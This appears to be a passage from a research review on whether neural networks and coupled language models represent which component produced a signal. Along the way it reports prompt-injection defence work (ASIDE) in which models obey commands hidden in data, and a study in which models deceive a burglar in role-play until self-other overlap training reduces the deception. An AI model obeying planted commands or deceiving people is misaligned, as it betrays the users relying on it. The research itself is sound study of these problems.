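1. They train a transcoder, a wide network that imitates the model's feedforward blocks with only a few features active at a time.
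2. They run the model on the prompt and replace the feedforward blocks with the transcoder, adding back its errors so that the output stays the same.
3. They hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values, which makes the direct effects between features linear.
4. They multiply each active feature's value by the weight that connects it to a later feature. The result is the strength of the edge between the two.
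5. They remove the features and edges that matter least to the output.

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the nonlinearity. Contributions still add at that point, so attributing this value avoids the ReLU problem. The method also works when the sum is negative and the feature stays off, so a researcher can see which signals kept it off. But Ameisen and colleagues show only active features by default, so a researcher has to know which inactive ones to include.

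A graph describes the substitute, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. The error terms are specific to one prompt, so the substitute matches the original exactly only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Without the error terms, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related objection that matching outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output.

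Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of suppressing it. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers. These results support using the graphs to find candidate routes, which patching can then test.

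The graph's treatment of attention is a more serious problem for shared caches. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In Xu's experiment, a graph could show the partner's priority flowing into the receiver's answer, but it would not explain why the receiver attended to the partner's entries. A distinction between own and external entries might operate at that step.

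Researchers have since extended the method to models with more than one kind of input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a Google model that reads images, and in *DifFRACT* (2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov apply it to FLUX.1, an image generator with a text stream and an image stream. In the blocks they studied, each stream has its own feedforward layers and the streams interact only through attention. The generator turns noise into a picture in four steps. For 20 image features, Mazur and colleagues summed the strengths of all edges in each graph by the stream they came from. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last.

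This is the closest existing measurement of how much one stream depends on another, feature by feature. Interventions supported it. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. On average, though, error terms accounted for 30% of the input to the image features. Mazur and colleagues also left out the 38 later blocks that process both streams jointly, partly because "from text to image" has a clear meaning only where a feedforward layer belongs to one stream.

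They also found a practical case in which the combined effect of two interventions wasn't the sum of their separate effects. One text feature, active on the word "dog", suppresses the image features for a cat. Reversing this feature in dog prompts produced no cats in 36 pictures, and suppressing the dog features produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The combined test used different intervention strengths, so the comparison isn't exact, but either intervention alone would have made the text feature seem unimportant.

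### When the streams influence each other

By the last step in FLUX.1, almost all of the attribution comes from the image stream. This leaves out the text's earlier influence, because each graph covers only one step and counts the incoming image as the image stream's own. That image came from earlier steps, which the text largely determined.

The same problem affects any two components that exchange signals repeatedly. Suppose A and B each have a state, and at every step each keeps 80% of its own state and takes 20% of the other's. The table shows how much of A's state comes from each component's starting state.

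| Step | From A's starting signal | From B's starting signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 32% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 50.3% | 49.7% |

Looking at step 10 alone, a researcher would attribute 80% of A's new state to A. Tracing that state back to the start reduces A's share to about 50%, because what A kept already contained signals from B. At step 2, 68% of A's state traces back to A, including four percentage points from a signal that went from A to B and came back. That signal counts as A's own if origin means where it began, but as external if it means where the signal was last sent from.

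The shares in real models will not follow such a neat pattern, because these models receive new tokens at each step and contain nonlinearities. An activation's origin is still a matter of degree, which depends on the rule for dividing credit and on how far back the researcher traces the activation.

The Bicameral Model has this kind of feedback. Flamant and colleagues keep the coupling off while the auxiliary reads its tool instructions, so the primary doesn't affect the auxiliary's states at that stage. They turn on the coupling in both directions when the primary starts to read the user's question. From then on, the auxiliary can influence even the primary's representation of the question.

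Path patching requires a graph without loops, but two models that influence each other form a loop. A researcher therefore has to unroll the system over time, drawing a separate copy of each model for every step. This removes the loop because model A at step 5 can affect model B at step 6, but no later step can affect an earlier one. If a signal can stay in its current model or cross to the other at every step, it has 1,024 possible routes after 10 steps and more than 10³⁰ after 100. The researcher can group these routes, for instance by how often the signal crossed.

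The researcher must also decide how B behaves after the intervention. Changing B's signal at one step and holding its later signals at their recorded values gives the direct effect on A, while letting B respond also includes the feedback. The models' text needs similar control, because one changed token can change all the text after it. Forcing the runs with and without the intervention to use the same tokens isolates the influence that travels through activations.

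### Reading the source from the state

Even a complete unrolled trace uses records that the network doesn't have. To look for a source signal in the state itself, the researcher has to examine the state alone, usually with a probe trained on activations labelled by source. Feedback makes labelling harder because a state that is 68% A's has no obvious label. Signals from the first exchange are easier to use.

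As the first section explained, an accurate probe may be detecting the topic, and the network may not use what the probe finds. The probe's result may also be less specific than it appears. Suppose A marks everything it writes with a 1 in a third entry, and B leaves that entry at 0. Their contributions then sum to (3, 4, 1). A probe can detect that A contributed, but neither the probe nor the network can tell from the marker which part of (3, 4) came from A.

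A probe can also be too simple or too powerful. Suppose one activation is +1 if a signal came from A and −1 if it came from B, and another is +1 if A is reading the signal and −1 if B is. The signal is "own" when the two numbers are equal. No weighted sum of them separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, so a linear probe fails even though the two activations contain all the information needed. A probe with a hidden layer can succeed by multiplying the two numbers, but then the probe is computing the relation, and the network may never have computed it.

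For this reason, success with a single linear probe that classifies signals as own or external for both readers is more informative than success with a separate probe for each reader. Separate probes could succeed by detecting only the fixed label "from A". If the single probe fails, that is weaker evidence, because the network might represent the distinction in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

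### Changing one part of the state

A researcher can test whether a network uses a source signal by editing its state along a few directions, as Li and colleagues did. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which can learn the directions to change.

The researcher first writes down a small causal model, such as "if the signal is external, ignore its priority", then searches for a subspace of the network's activations that acts as the variable "own or external". *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how the software rotates the activations from two runs, swaps the chosen coordinates and rotates the result back before the network continues. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after a swap match those of the causal model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023)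 explains that the usual score is the proportion of swaps for which the two agree.

A high score is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the network's behaviour has to change in the predicted way. But the search can find a subspace that the network doesn't normally use, a failure that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. For example, suppose an own signal gives the state (1, 0) and an external one gives (−1, 0). Later layers ignore the first entry, but they would respond if the second changed.

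Suppose the search picks the diagonal direction, along which both entries rise together. Copying the own signal's value along this direction into the external state changes (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The network's answer changes because the second entry is now 1. The first entry still has no effect on the answer, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that they had found the source signal the network uses. They can detect the mistake by replacing the whole state, because (1, 0) leaves the answer unchanged.

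This illusion arises because the intervention creates a state that never occurs naturally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a related requirement for attribution methods: their scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the model must have trained on the kinds of altered states those interventions create. The second condition is hard to meet for models that never received a partner's activations in training, like those in Xu's experiment.

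The mapping between the network and the causal model can also be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that researchers treat a well-fitting mapping as sufficient evidence for the causal model. A rotation is fairly restrictive, but a more general function could itself compute the distinction, as a powerful probe can. The researcher should therefore test the mapping on new content and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

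The swap should also have opposite effects on A and B. If it affects both in the same way, the subspace holds only the kind of fixed label described in the first section.

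## When does training keep two signals apart inside one layer?

A search for a source signal can succeed only if the shared state contains one. Suppose a reader, such as a later layer or a probe, receives a single state that is its own half the time and external the other half. Let p(x) be the probability that an own signal produces the state x, and q(x) the probability that an external signal does. The best possible reader chooses the more probable source for each state, and it is right with probability

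½ + ¼ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible states. If own signals produce +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest, and external signals do the opposite, the best reader is right 70% of the time. If both sources have the same distribution, the sum is zero and the reader can only guess. A larger network or more training data can't help.

The same limit applies when the layer adds two signals. Suppose A's and B's contributions come independently from the same distribution. If their sum is (3, 4), A is as likely to have contributed (2, 1) and B (1, 3) as the reverse. The estimate of A's contribution with the smallest expected squared error is half the sum, (1.5, 2), and the same is true for B's. Exact copies coupled without a translator, as in one version of the Bicameral Model, come close to this situation, although their different texts still make their states differ.

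A reader with a private cache or a saved copy of its own output has more information than s provides, so the limit no longer applies. Without either, the reader can tell the two signals apart only if training makes their distributions different.

### How strong a marker has to be

Suppose training adds a source vector to every external state, shifting it by 2 units along one direction. Everything else the state encodes adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction. The best threshold is halfway between the two groups of states, 1 unit from each group's average, and it classifies a single state correctly 84% of the time. Averaging four independent positions halves the noise, so the threshold is 2 standard deviations from each average and accuracy rises to 98%. But states in the same text are rarely independent. If the noise at any two positions has a correlation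 of 0.5, averaging four positions raises accuracy to only 90%.

The marker also has to remain detectable in later layers. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of marking data, meaning text that a language model should process but not obey. One adds a learned vector to each data token's vector, and the other rotates the token's vector by 90 degrees, turning each pair of entries (x, y) into (−y, x). With either marker, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B separated data from instructions perfectly at the input. In later layers, the probe's accuracy with the added vector fell to about that of an ordinary model, which has to infer the role from context. Accuracy with the rotation remained the highest throughout.

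The model also used the rotation. When Zverev and colleagues removed it from commands hidden in the data, the model obeyed those commands almost twice as often. This marker is not an emergent source signal, because engineers supplied it and it distinguishes two roles of text rather than two models. But it shows that a marker's form can affect how long it lasts. Rotation works because token vectors occupy only part of the available space. If they were spread evenly in all directions, rotating them would leave their distribution unchanged and the marker would be useless.

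### Separation by random keys

Two signals with the same distribution can share a vector if the network first multiplies each by its own key. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, used this method to process several inputs at once. In its simplest form, a key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each entry of the vector. If ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the layer holds

s = k₁ ⊙ a + k₂ ⊙ b

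Multiplying s by k₁ again cancels the first key, because both 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) equal 1. The result is a plus a copy of b with scrambled signs. This noise is as long as b, so the reader doesn't recover a exactly. But the noise points in a random direction, so when a reader measures a particular pattern in a, it picks up only the small part of the noise along that pattern.

Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.5 for 4 dimensions and 0.03 for 1,024. Menet and colleagues calculate that the chance of two keys lying 20 degrees or more from perpendicular is at most 79% with 16 entries and 5% with 64. Each extra signal adds noise, so the width of the layer limits how many signals it can hold. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) uses the same approach of binding, joint processing and unbinding, with the network split between a transmitter and a receiver.

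A key helps only if later layers can undo it, which they can learn to do during training. In the image version of MIMONets, the keys can keep their random starting values while the network learns the matrices that recover each signal. This matters for emergence because separately initialised output weights might act much like random keys. A and B would then write in nearly perpendicular directions from the start, and later layers would only have to learn which directions belong to which component. If A and B were exact copies, they would not have this advantage. This argument is geometric and has not been tested in coupled language models.

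### Networks that read several images at once

Image recognition offers direct evidence that training can keep signals apart. Engineers often average the predictions of several networks, which is more reliable than using one but takes more computation. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, obtained several predictions from a single network. Their design, MIMO (multi-input multi-output), takes in two or more images at once and has a separate output, or head, for each. All the images pass through the same hidden layers.

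During training, each input receives an independently drawn image, and the loss scores each head only on its own image. If the first image shows a dog, the first head has to output "dog" whatever the second image shows. The loss doesn't specify how the hidden layers should divide the work. After training, every input receives the same image, and the software averages the heads' predictions.

Havasi and colleagues tested whether the hidden layers kept the images apart by holding one image fixed, varying the other and measuring the variance of each hidden unit. They averaged this variance over many fixed images, then swapped the two images' roles and repeated the procedure. For example, if both inputs have a variance of 1, a unit that computes 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ has a variance of 9 from the first input and 0.01 from the second. In a network with 8,190 hidden units and two images, nearly every unit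 varied with one image and hardly at all with the other. Because the researchers changed the inputs directly, this is causal evidence of which image drives which unit, and it doesn't depend on a probe.

The same paper also tests a network with several heads but only one input. Its heads gave nearly identical predictions because they all used the same features, whereas MIMO's predictions differed as much as those of separately trained networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, MIMO was 82.0% accurate and the one-input network 79.5%. Adding outputs alone therefore doesn't make a network divide into separate parts. However, this comparison concerns how much the predictions differ, since a network with one input has no second signal to keep apart.

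### From separate encoders to separate channels

MIMO's first layer adds two signals, as in the example of A and B. *MixMo* (Ramé, Sun and Cord, 2021) points out that feeding two images into this layer together is equivalent to encoding them separately and adding the results, c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂). Later layers receive only this sum. After training, each of the 16 channels in the first layer of MixMo's own network carried a strong signal from only one encoder, which matches the solution where A writes only to some entries and B only to others.

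Only part of this separation emerged during training. Each image already had its own encoder, and the training targets determined which encoder each head should rely on. The network learned to assign the encoders to different channels and to keep them separate throughout the rest of the network.

Ramé and colleagues also tried replacing the separate encoders with a shared one. In these experiments, the software pasted a patch of one encoded image over the other about half the time and added the two otherwise. When it assigned the images to the heads at random, nothing indicated which image each head should classify, and the error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 0.687. The error was 0.563 with two encoders and 0.604 for a network with one encoder and one head. With a shared encoder, it fell to 0.598 when the first head always had to classify the image that made up more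 of the mixture, so an image's share of the mixture can act as a source signal. These figures come from tests with the same image in both inputs, so they measure the effect of confusing the sources only indirectly.

Differences in strength can also keep two signals apart. Suppose A and B each write one of a fixed set of vectors, and the layer averages them. "Speed" from A and "reliability" from B then give the same state as the reverse. If the layer instead gives A a weight of ⅔ and B a weight of ⅓, the two cases give different states. *MUX* (2026) analyses which weights allow exact recovery when a language model packs several reasoning tokens into one vector. This recovery relies on a limited set of possible tokens. If A and B could write any vectors, infinitely many pairs would give the same weighted sum, even with unequal weights.

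### Different inputs in use

MIMO and MixMo process copies of one image after training, so MIMONets better tests whether separation holds for different inputs. Its image version binds each encoded image with a key, adds the results and processes the sum. It then recovers a vector for each image and passes each to the same final classifier. On CIFAR-100 it was 83.2% accurate with one image at a time, 82.3% with two and 78.4% with four. During training, Menet and colleagues also penalised weights that would distort the angles between vectors, so the task alone did not produce this separation.

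Transformers have an additional difficulty because attention reduces the match between two positions to a single score. If two streams share one vector, this score is roughly the sum of their separate scores, even when random keys remove any match between one stream and the other. Suppose the first stream's scores for two earlier positions are 4 and 0, and the second stream's are 0 and 4. Both totals are 4, so each stream attends equally to both positions.

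Menet and colleagues avoided this blurring with a different form of attention. On a task where the model has to recall the item paired with a cue, their network reached 96.5% accuracy with two streams, while DataMUX, an earlier method that uses ordinary attention, reached 20.0%. Language models that merge their residual streams could have the same problem in every attention layer after the merge. An attention head that reads only A's subspace would avoid it, but DataMUX apparently didn't learn that solution.

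### Why the subnetworks share no features

Keeping signals apart uses capacity. In *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures*, Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022) compared how strongly the two heads of a small MixMo network used each feature in its last layer. The overlap was only 4.9%, and they also measured the same division in the middle layers. They describe the subnetworks as "fully independent in the core network".

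When a network is split into two equal subnetworks, each has half the features in a layer and a quarter of the connections to the next. The other half of the connections would link the two subnetworks, so the network can't use them. Both subnetworks also have to learn generic features, such as edges, even though they could in principle share one copy. Adding more subnetworks makes these problems worse. In MixMo, the accuracy of a single subnetwork fell from 82.3% with two images to 79.5% with three.

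Sun and colleagues say the two heads don't share units because their images are independent. If both heads relied on the same unit to detect flowers, and only the first image contained a flower, no value of that unit would be right for both heads.

They tested this explanation by giving the heads the missing information. When the software mixes two images by pasting patches, it has a record of which image each location came from. It can therefore filter the features by location before passing them to each head, a step they call unmixing. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100.

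| Version | Overlap between heads | Accuracy of one subnetwork | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMo | 4.9% | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| With unmixing | 99.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| With unmixing and matching encoders | 99.4% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| With matching encoders and unmixing that fades out | 64.4% | 76.7% | 79.0% |

Unmixing made the two subnetworks identical, so averaging them had no benefit. Performance was also unstable at first because the same feature could represent different things in the two images. Starting both encoders with the same weights fixed the instability. Phasing out the filter during training left the subnetworks partly separate.

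An external cue to a signal's source can evidently replace an internal one. Once the software sorted the features by image, the network no longer had to keep them in separate channels. The coupled language models described earlier also have external cues, such as separate caches, positions and names. Training may therefore put little pressure on them to develop a source signal in their activations.

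### When separation is worth its cost

A network can separate signals that aren't fully independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when each signal should have its own units. Their theory covers linear networks that must reproduce every signal, with non-negative units and a training penalty on large values.

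Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1. Two separate units need an offset of 1 each to stay non-negative, for a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A mixed unit that carries the sum of the sources needs an offset of 2 if both can be −1 at once. Its penalty is 2² = 4, so separate units have the lower penalty. If the sources are never both so low that their sum falls below −1, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1. Its penalty is then 1, which is lower than that of separate units. The other penalties are the same for separate and mixed units.

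Whether training keeps two signals apart depends mainly on whether all combinations of their extreme values occur in the data. In nonlinear networks, removing such combinations made units respond to several sources, while correlating the sources without removing any combinations had less effect. Two agents that take turns, so that one is always active, would never produce the combination in which both are idle. A layer might then mix their signals even though the agents do different things.

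This result only partly applies to a shared layer. The residual stream can hold negative values, so the pressure from offsets doesn't apply there, but it may apply to hidden units that can't be negative. In one of the tests by Dorrell and colleagues, networks without these constraints did not separate even independent sources. Mixed units don't imply lost information, because in the theory the network can still reconstruct every source exactly, so a probe might find the source of a signal even in a layer where no single unit belongs to one component.

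### What a shared goal should do

Havasi and colleagues also varied how often both inputs received the same image during training. Their standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was too small to hold two independent subnetworks, but repeating the image let the subnetworks share features. When the image was repeated 60% of the time, accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network. As repetition approached 100%, the predictions became so similar that averaging them no longer helped.

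Training may merge the signals of two components that share a goal. Suppose A and B produce estimates a and b of the same quantity, and both need only the average. They can compute it from the sum a + b, so keeping the estimates apart would waste capacity.

Unequal reliability can make it useful to distinguish the sources of two estimates. If A's errors have a variance of 1 and B's a variance of 4, the best combination of their estimates is 0.8a + 0.2b. As long as these variances stay fixed, A and B can learn to scale their outputs by these weights, and later layers can use the sum without distinguishing its sources. But if the less reliable component changes from case to case, and only later layers have the information to identify it, those layers must be able to distinguish A's contribution to the sum from B's.

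Training on a shared goal should preserve a source signal mainly where reliability varies or where each component also has its own task. It should therefore favour a source signal more in the Bicameral Model, whose two models have different tasks, than in Bridge, whose streams all have the same task.

### A source signal without a self

In the image experiments, the source of a feature can be read from the layer, and the heads use that information. The first head relies on features of the first image, while the second head ignores them. But the first image is the first head's "own" only because the loss pairs them, not because the head produced it. The channels are also symmetric, so pairing the heads with the opposite inputs before training would have produced the same kind of network with different labels.

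These networks also don't act, so a head's prediction never affects the next image. The singing cricket can use the timing of its own song to recognise the sound that follows, but an image network has no comparable relation to learn. It can learn that a signal arrived through the first channel, but a signal produced by another network could arrive the same way.

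## Do trained agents represent themselves and others separately?

Unlike the image networks, an agent acts and can keep a record of what it has just done. If it can also predict how its action will change its inputs, it can treat any departure from the prediction as a sign of an outside cause. Cognitive scientists call a mechanism that compares predicted and actual inputs a comparator.

### How a comparator works

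The idea comes from accounts of how animals control movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, called the efference copy. A forward model uses this copy to predict the sensory input that the movement should produce. The brain then compares this prediction, called the corollary discharge, with the actual input. If the two match, the animal probably caused the sensation itself.

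A component in a shared layer could do the same by subtracting from s a saved copy of its own contribution. Its effect on s is easy to predict here because the layer only adds. If a gate rescales A's signal, or several layers transform it before A reads the result, A has to learn a forward model of those steps.

A comparator's output depends on which agent uses it. Two agents with identical comparators can watch the same arm move, and one can classify the movement as its own while the other classifies it as someone else's, because each checks the movement against its own commands. A fixed marker for "from A" can't produce this difference, but a comparator needs a private record of the agent's own actions to do so.

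### A simulated hand

Infants begin to watch their own hands at two to three months of age. In *Generation mechanism of cell assembly to store information about hand recognition*, Homma (2019) analysed a small network that learns to do something similar. Its two "hands" and the other objects are all squares on a grid. The 48 hidden units receive visual input, a sense of where the hands are (proprioception), and the prediction of a simple forward model that Homma supplied. Training penalises the distance between each hand and the centre of the field of view. The network receives no labels showing which squares are hands.

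The network learned to use the prediction. Removing either the sight of the hands or the forward model's output made the hands reach the centre less often, although proprioception alone could have guided them there. Look-alike objects made the task harder, and the success rate was low with 20 in view. Homma attributes this to the network taking longer to find the one object that matches all three kinds of input.

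During training, some hidden units formed a strongly connected group with outputs close to their maximum. Late in training, deleting this group reduced the success rate by 82% on average, and by almost the same percentage whatever other objects were in view. Homma concludes that the group stores the information needed to tell the hand from other objects. The deletion doesn't establish this, because a group that only moved the hands towards the centre would also be needed whatever else was in view.

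### A robot in front of a mirror

In the second case, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, had a physical humanoid robot wave its arm left and right in front of a mirror, pausing at random so that the movement had no regular rhythm. The robot first spent about ten seconds learning a forward model to predict the position of its hand in the camera image from its joint angles. It then kept waving and added up evidence that it was causing the movement it saw.

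For a single measurement, each new observation changes the evidence L as follows:

L ← L − ½(e²/σ² + ln σ² + ln 2π) + ln p

Here e is the difference between the predicted and observed positions, σ is the error the robot expects, and p is the probability that the motion in the image is an effect of the robot's own movement. A classifier that Lanillos and colleagues trained beforehand supplies p. With σ = 1, an error of 3 lowers L by 4.5 more than an error of 0 does, which makes the observation about 90 times less likely under the robot's model of itself, so a few large errors are enough to rule out "self".

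The robot recognised itself in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions in front of the mirror. When it faced a similar robot that made the same movements at different times, it found no stable relation between its commands and what it saw, and it classified the other robot as "not self" every time. It also classified a person who tried to copy its movements as "not self".

The method would fail with a perfectly synchronised partner, which Lanillos and colleagues expect their robot to identify as itself. They note that people also feel in control of an arm that always moves in step with their commands. A comparator tests whether a component can predict a signal from its own actions, which is a good guide to the signal's origin only if other components are hard to predict.

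Copies of one language model are a hard case for telling self from other by prediction, because with similar prompts they may compute nearly the same thing. Copy A could then predict copy B's contribution and classify it as its own. Similarly, in the Bicameral Model, a primary model that already expected the calculator to return 12 would find no mismatch when the result arrived. Copy A could also make the opposite error and classify random noise in its own output as external, because it could not predict the noise.

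Critics of the comparator as an account of human experience argue that a match between prediction and sensation isn't enough, and that people must also detect contingencies and infer causes. Lanillos and colleagues respond by combining prediction error with the contingency classifier. However, they designed both comparisons and the rule for combining them, so their robot shows that a comparator can work but doesn't show that training will produce one. Homma's network is closer to an emergent case because it received the prediction as an input and had to learn how to use it.

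### What information is about and who computed it

Most research on self and other in trained agents is about whether information about the agent itself differs from information about someone else, not about where a signal originates. The two questions are independent, as the following table shows for two components that both represent plans.

| | About A | About B |
|---|---|---|
| Computed by A | A's own plan | A's guess at B's plan |
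| Computed by B | B's guess at A's plan | B's own plan |

Studies of how agents represent others usually compare representations about one agent with representations about another. A source signal instead distinguishes representations by which agent produced them. When each agent has a private network, A produces every representation inside A's network.

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks in a flat world, with the highest reward when each agent went to a different landmark. They then trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's hidden layers where each of the three would end up. From the first hidden layer, the probe predicted the other agents' destinations with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It generally predicted the agent's own destination more accurately.

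The probe was less accurate on the raw observations than on the first layer, so the first layer had made the information more explicit. Accuracy was also lower in the second layer, perhaps because that layer is closer to the choice of action. "Intention" may overstate what the probe detected, since it beat chance at the first step, before any agent had moved. This suggests that it relied partly on which agent stood near which landmark.

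Matiisen and colleagues also found that such a probe can easily mislead. At first, one agent ended up at the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could score almost perfectly by always predicting that landmark. They shuffled the agents' order between episodes to prevent this. They did not test whether the agents used the decoded information by changing it. The agents also did not have to work out which position was their own, because each observation listed the agent's own position and the others' positions in separate places.

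### Activity shared between two networks

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) did intervene in a more recent study, *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of interacting mice, then applied the same analysis to pairs of artificial agents.

The analysis computes the covariance between every neuron in one brain and every neuron in the other. It then finds the weighted sum of neurons in each brain that gives the largest covariance between the two sums, then the next such pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The pairs that correlate above chance form the shared subspace, and the rest of each animal's activity forms its unique subspace. For example, if each brain has two neurons, and only the first neuron in mouse A and the second in mouse B rise and fall together, those two neurons are the shared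 part and the other two are unique.

In the mice, the shared subspace accounted for about 30% of the variance in the activity of inhibitory neurons, but only about 5% in excitatory ones. The subspace disappeared when a divider separated the animals.

The artificial agents were a "chaser", which earned rewards for colliding with its partner, and an "explorer", which earned them for visiting new tiles. Each had its own recurrent network of 256 units, and they shared no parameters. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained other pairs without rewards for social behaviour. The socially trained pairs developed significantly more shared dimensions than the control pairs, which had almost none even when they could see the whole arena, so a common view of the world doesn't explain the result.

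"Shared" here means correlated, since neither network received any of the other's activations. If the chaser has a unit for "the explorer is on my left" and the explorer has one for "the chaser is on my right", the two units may be correlated even though each network computed its own from its own observations. In a shared layer, both components read the same vector s, so their activations there are identical and the analysis would classify everything that varies as shared. The analysis could be useful only in the private layers before or after the merge.

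The unique subspace is whatever remains after the analysis removes the correlated part. It could hold noise or a map of the tiles, so being in it doesn't mean that a signal is represented as the agent's own. In the mice, the unique subspace mainly reflected the animal's own behaviour, but the shared subspace reflected both animals' behaviour. A network that used this split to tell self from other would therefore have signals about itself in both subspaces.

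To test whether the shared dimensions mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed the top ten from the chaser's network state, h, before each action. This replaced h with h − WWᵀh, where the columns of W are those ten dimensions. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, stayed further away and had it in view less of the time. Removing a similar amount of variance at random had no significant effect.

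The experiment supports a narrower claim than UCLA Health's press release, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, which calls the result direct evidence that synchronised patterns drive social interaction. In the socially trained agents, the top shared dimension carried more information about the partner's behaviour than the network as a whole did. Removing such dimensions takes away some of the chaser's information about the explorer, and a chaser that can't keep track of its target will catch it less often, whether or not the two networks are synchronised. The random control matched the variance removed, but not the information about the partner. Matching both would help isolate the effect of synchrony.

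### A stable core in a robot's controller

In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (March 2026), Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson proposed that an agent's self is the part of its network that persists while its skills change. They trained one network to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, and repeated this cycle up to 50 times. Only the reward changed between phases.

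The researchers grouped hidden units that were active together and called the largest group in each layer the "self". To measure persistence across tasks, they matched units before and after each task change and compared their activity and their relations to other units. On average, the largest group changed 16.9 percentage points less than the remaining units. In the first layer, it grew to about 80 of the 150 units. In networks that learned only to walk, the largest group was much smaller and less clearly separated from the other units. The pattern also appeared in a six-legged robot and a robotic arm.

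Jhunjhunwala and colleagues then intervened while the robot learned a new behaviour. Freezing the incoming weights of units in the "self" group led to better performance than freezing those of the same number of other units, and scrambling the "self" units did more damage than scrambling others. Both effects were small, with median differences of 1.6% and 0.6% on the study's measure.

A simpler reading is that the network reuses features. The robot has the same legs, joints and sensors in all three tasks, so units that track, say, its tilt or knee angle remain useful when the reward changes. Training on several tasks encourages shared features, and these would also explain why freezing the group helps and scrambling it hurts. The floor, friction and gravity also stayed constant, so the stable group may represent the robot's surroundings as much as its body.

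Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reply that a generic shared core would be stable but wouldn't help to organise the body's actions across behaviours, whereas the group they found is stable and does help. This doesn't show whether the group is a model of the body or a generic shared core, because features that every behaviour reuses would also help to organise every behaviour. Changing the body and the world independently would be a better test. A model of the body should reorganise much more when the robot gets a longer leg than when it walks on a slippery floor.

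The measure may also favour large groups. Units belong to the same group because their activity is similar, so a unit in a large group has many near-duplicates and is easier to match after the task changes. Comparing the group with equally large sets of similar units elsewhere in the network, if such sets exist, would help rule this out.

The experiment contains no other agent, so it doesn't test whether the group distinguishes self from other. A network can have a stable model of its own body and still be unable to recognise a signal that something else produced. In a shared layer, B's contribution might be as constant across tasks as A's, and a test based only on persistence would then assign both to the "self".

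### Training a model to treat self and other alike

Researchers can also deliberately reduce the difference between self and other and observe the effects. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* to make language models less deceptive. They took the idea from research on empathy, which links altruism with similar brain responses to one's own and others' distress.

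The method uses pairs of prompts. One begins "You have the goal of stealing" an item and asks which room the model would suggest to itself, while the other replaces the model with a burglar called Bob. The model processes both, and training reduces the mean squared difference between its activations at one attention layer:

D = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the n activations for the self prompt and the Bob prompt, respectively. If these are (1, 2) and (3, 2), then D = (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The loss has no term for honesty or for any particular answer.

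In the main test, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks where it is. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers in this test and in two scenarios that differ more from the training prompts.

| Scenario | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
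| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, before → after | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room, before → after | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

The reduction is large, and in the two bigger models it extends to new scenarios. Mistral's failure on the treasure hunt shows that the reduction does not always generalize. Scores on a general chat benchmark rose slightly for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the other two.

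One objection is that a model needs to distinguish itself from others for many ordinary tasks. Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they changed activations at only one layer, with prompts specific to the task. They also tested the models on a scene in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time when asked where Bob thinks the object is, and CalmeRys did so in 95.2% of cases. This rules out a complete collapse of the distinction, but the test covered only one type of question.

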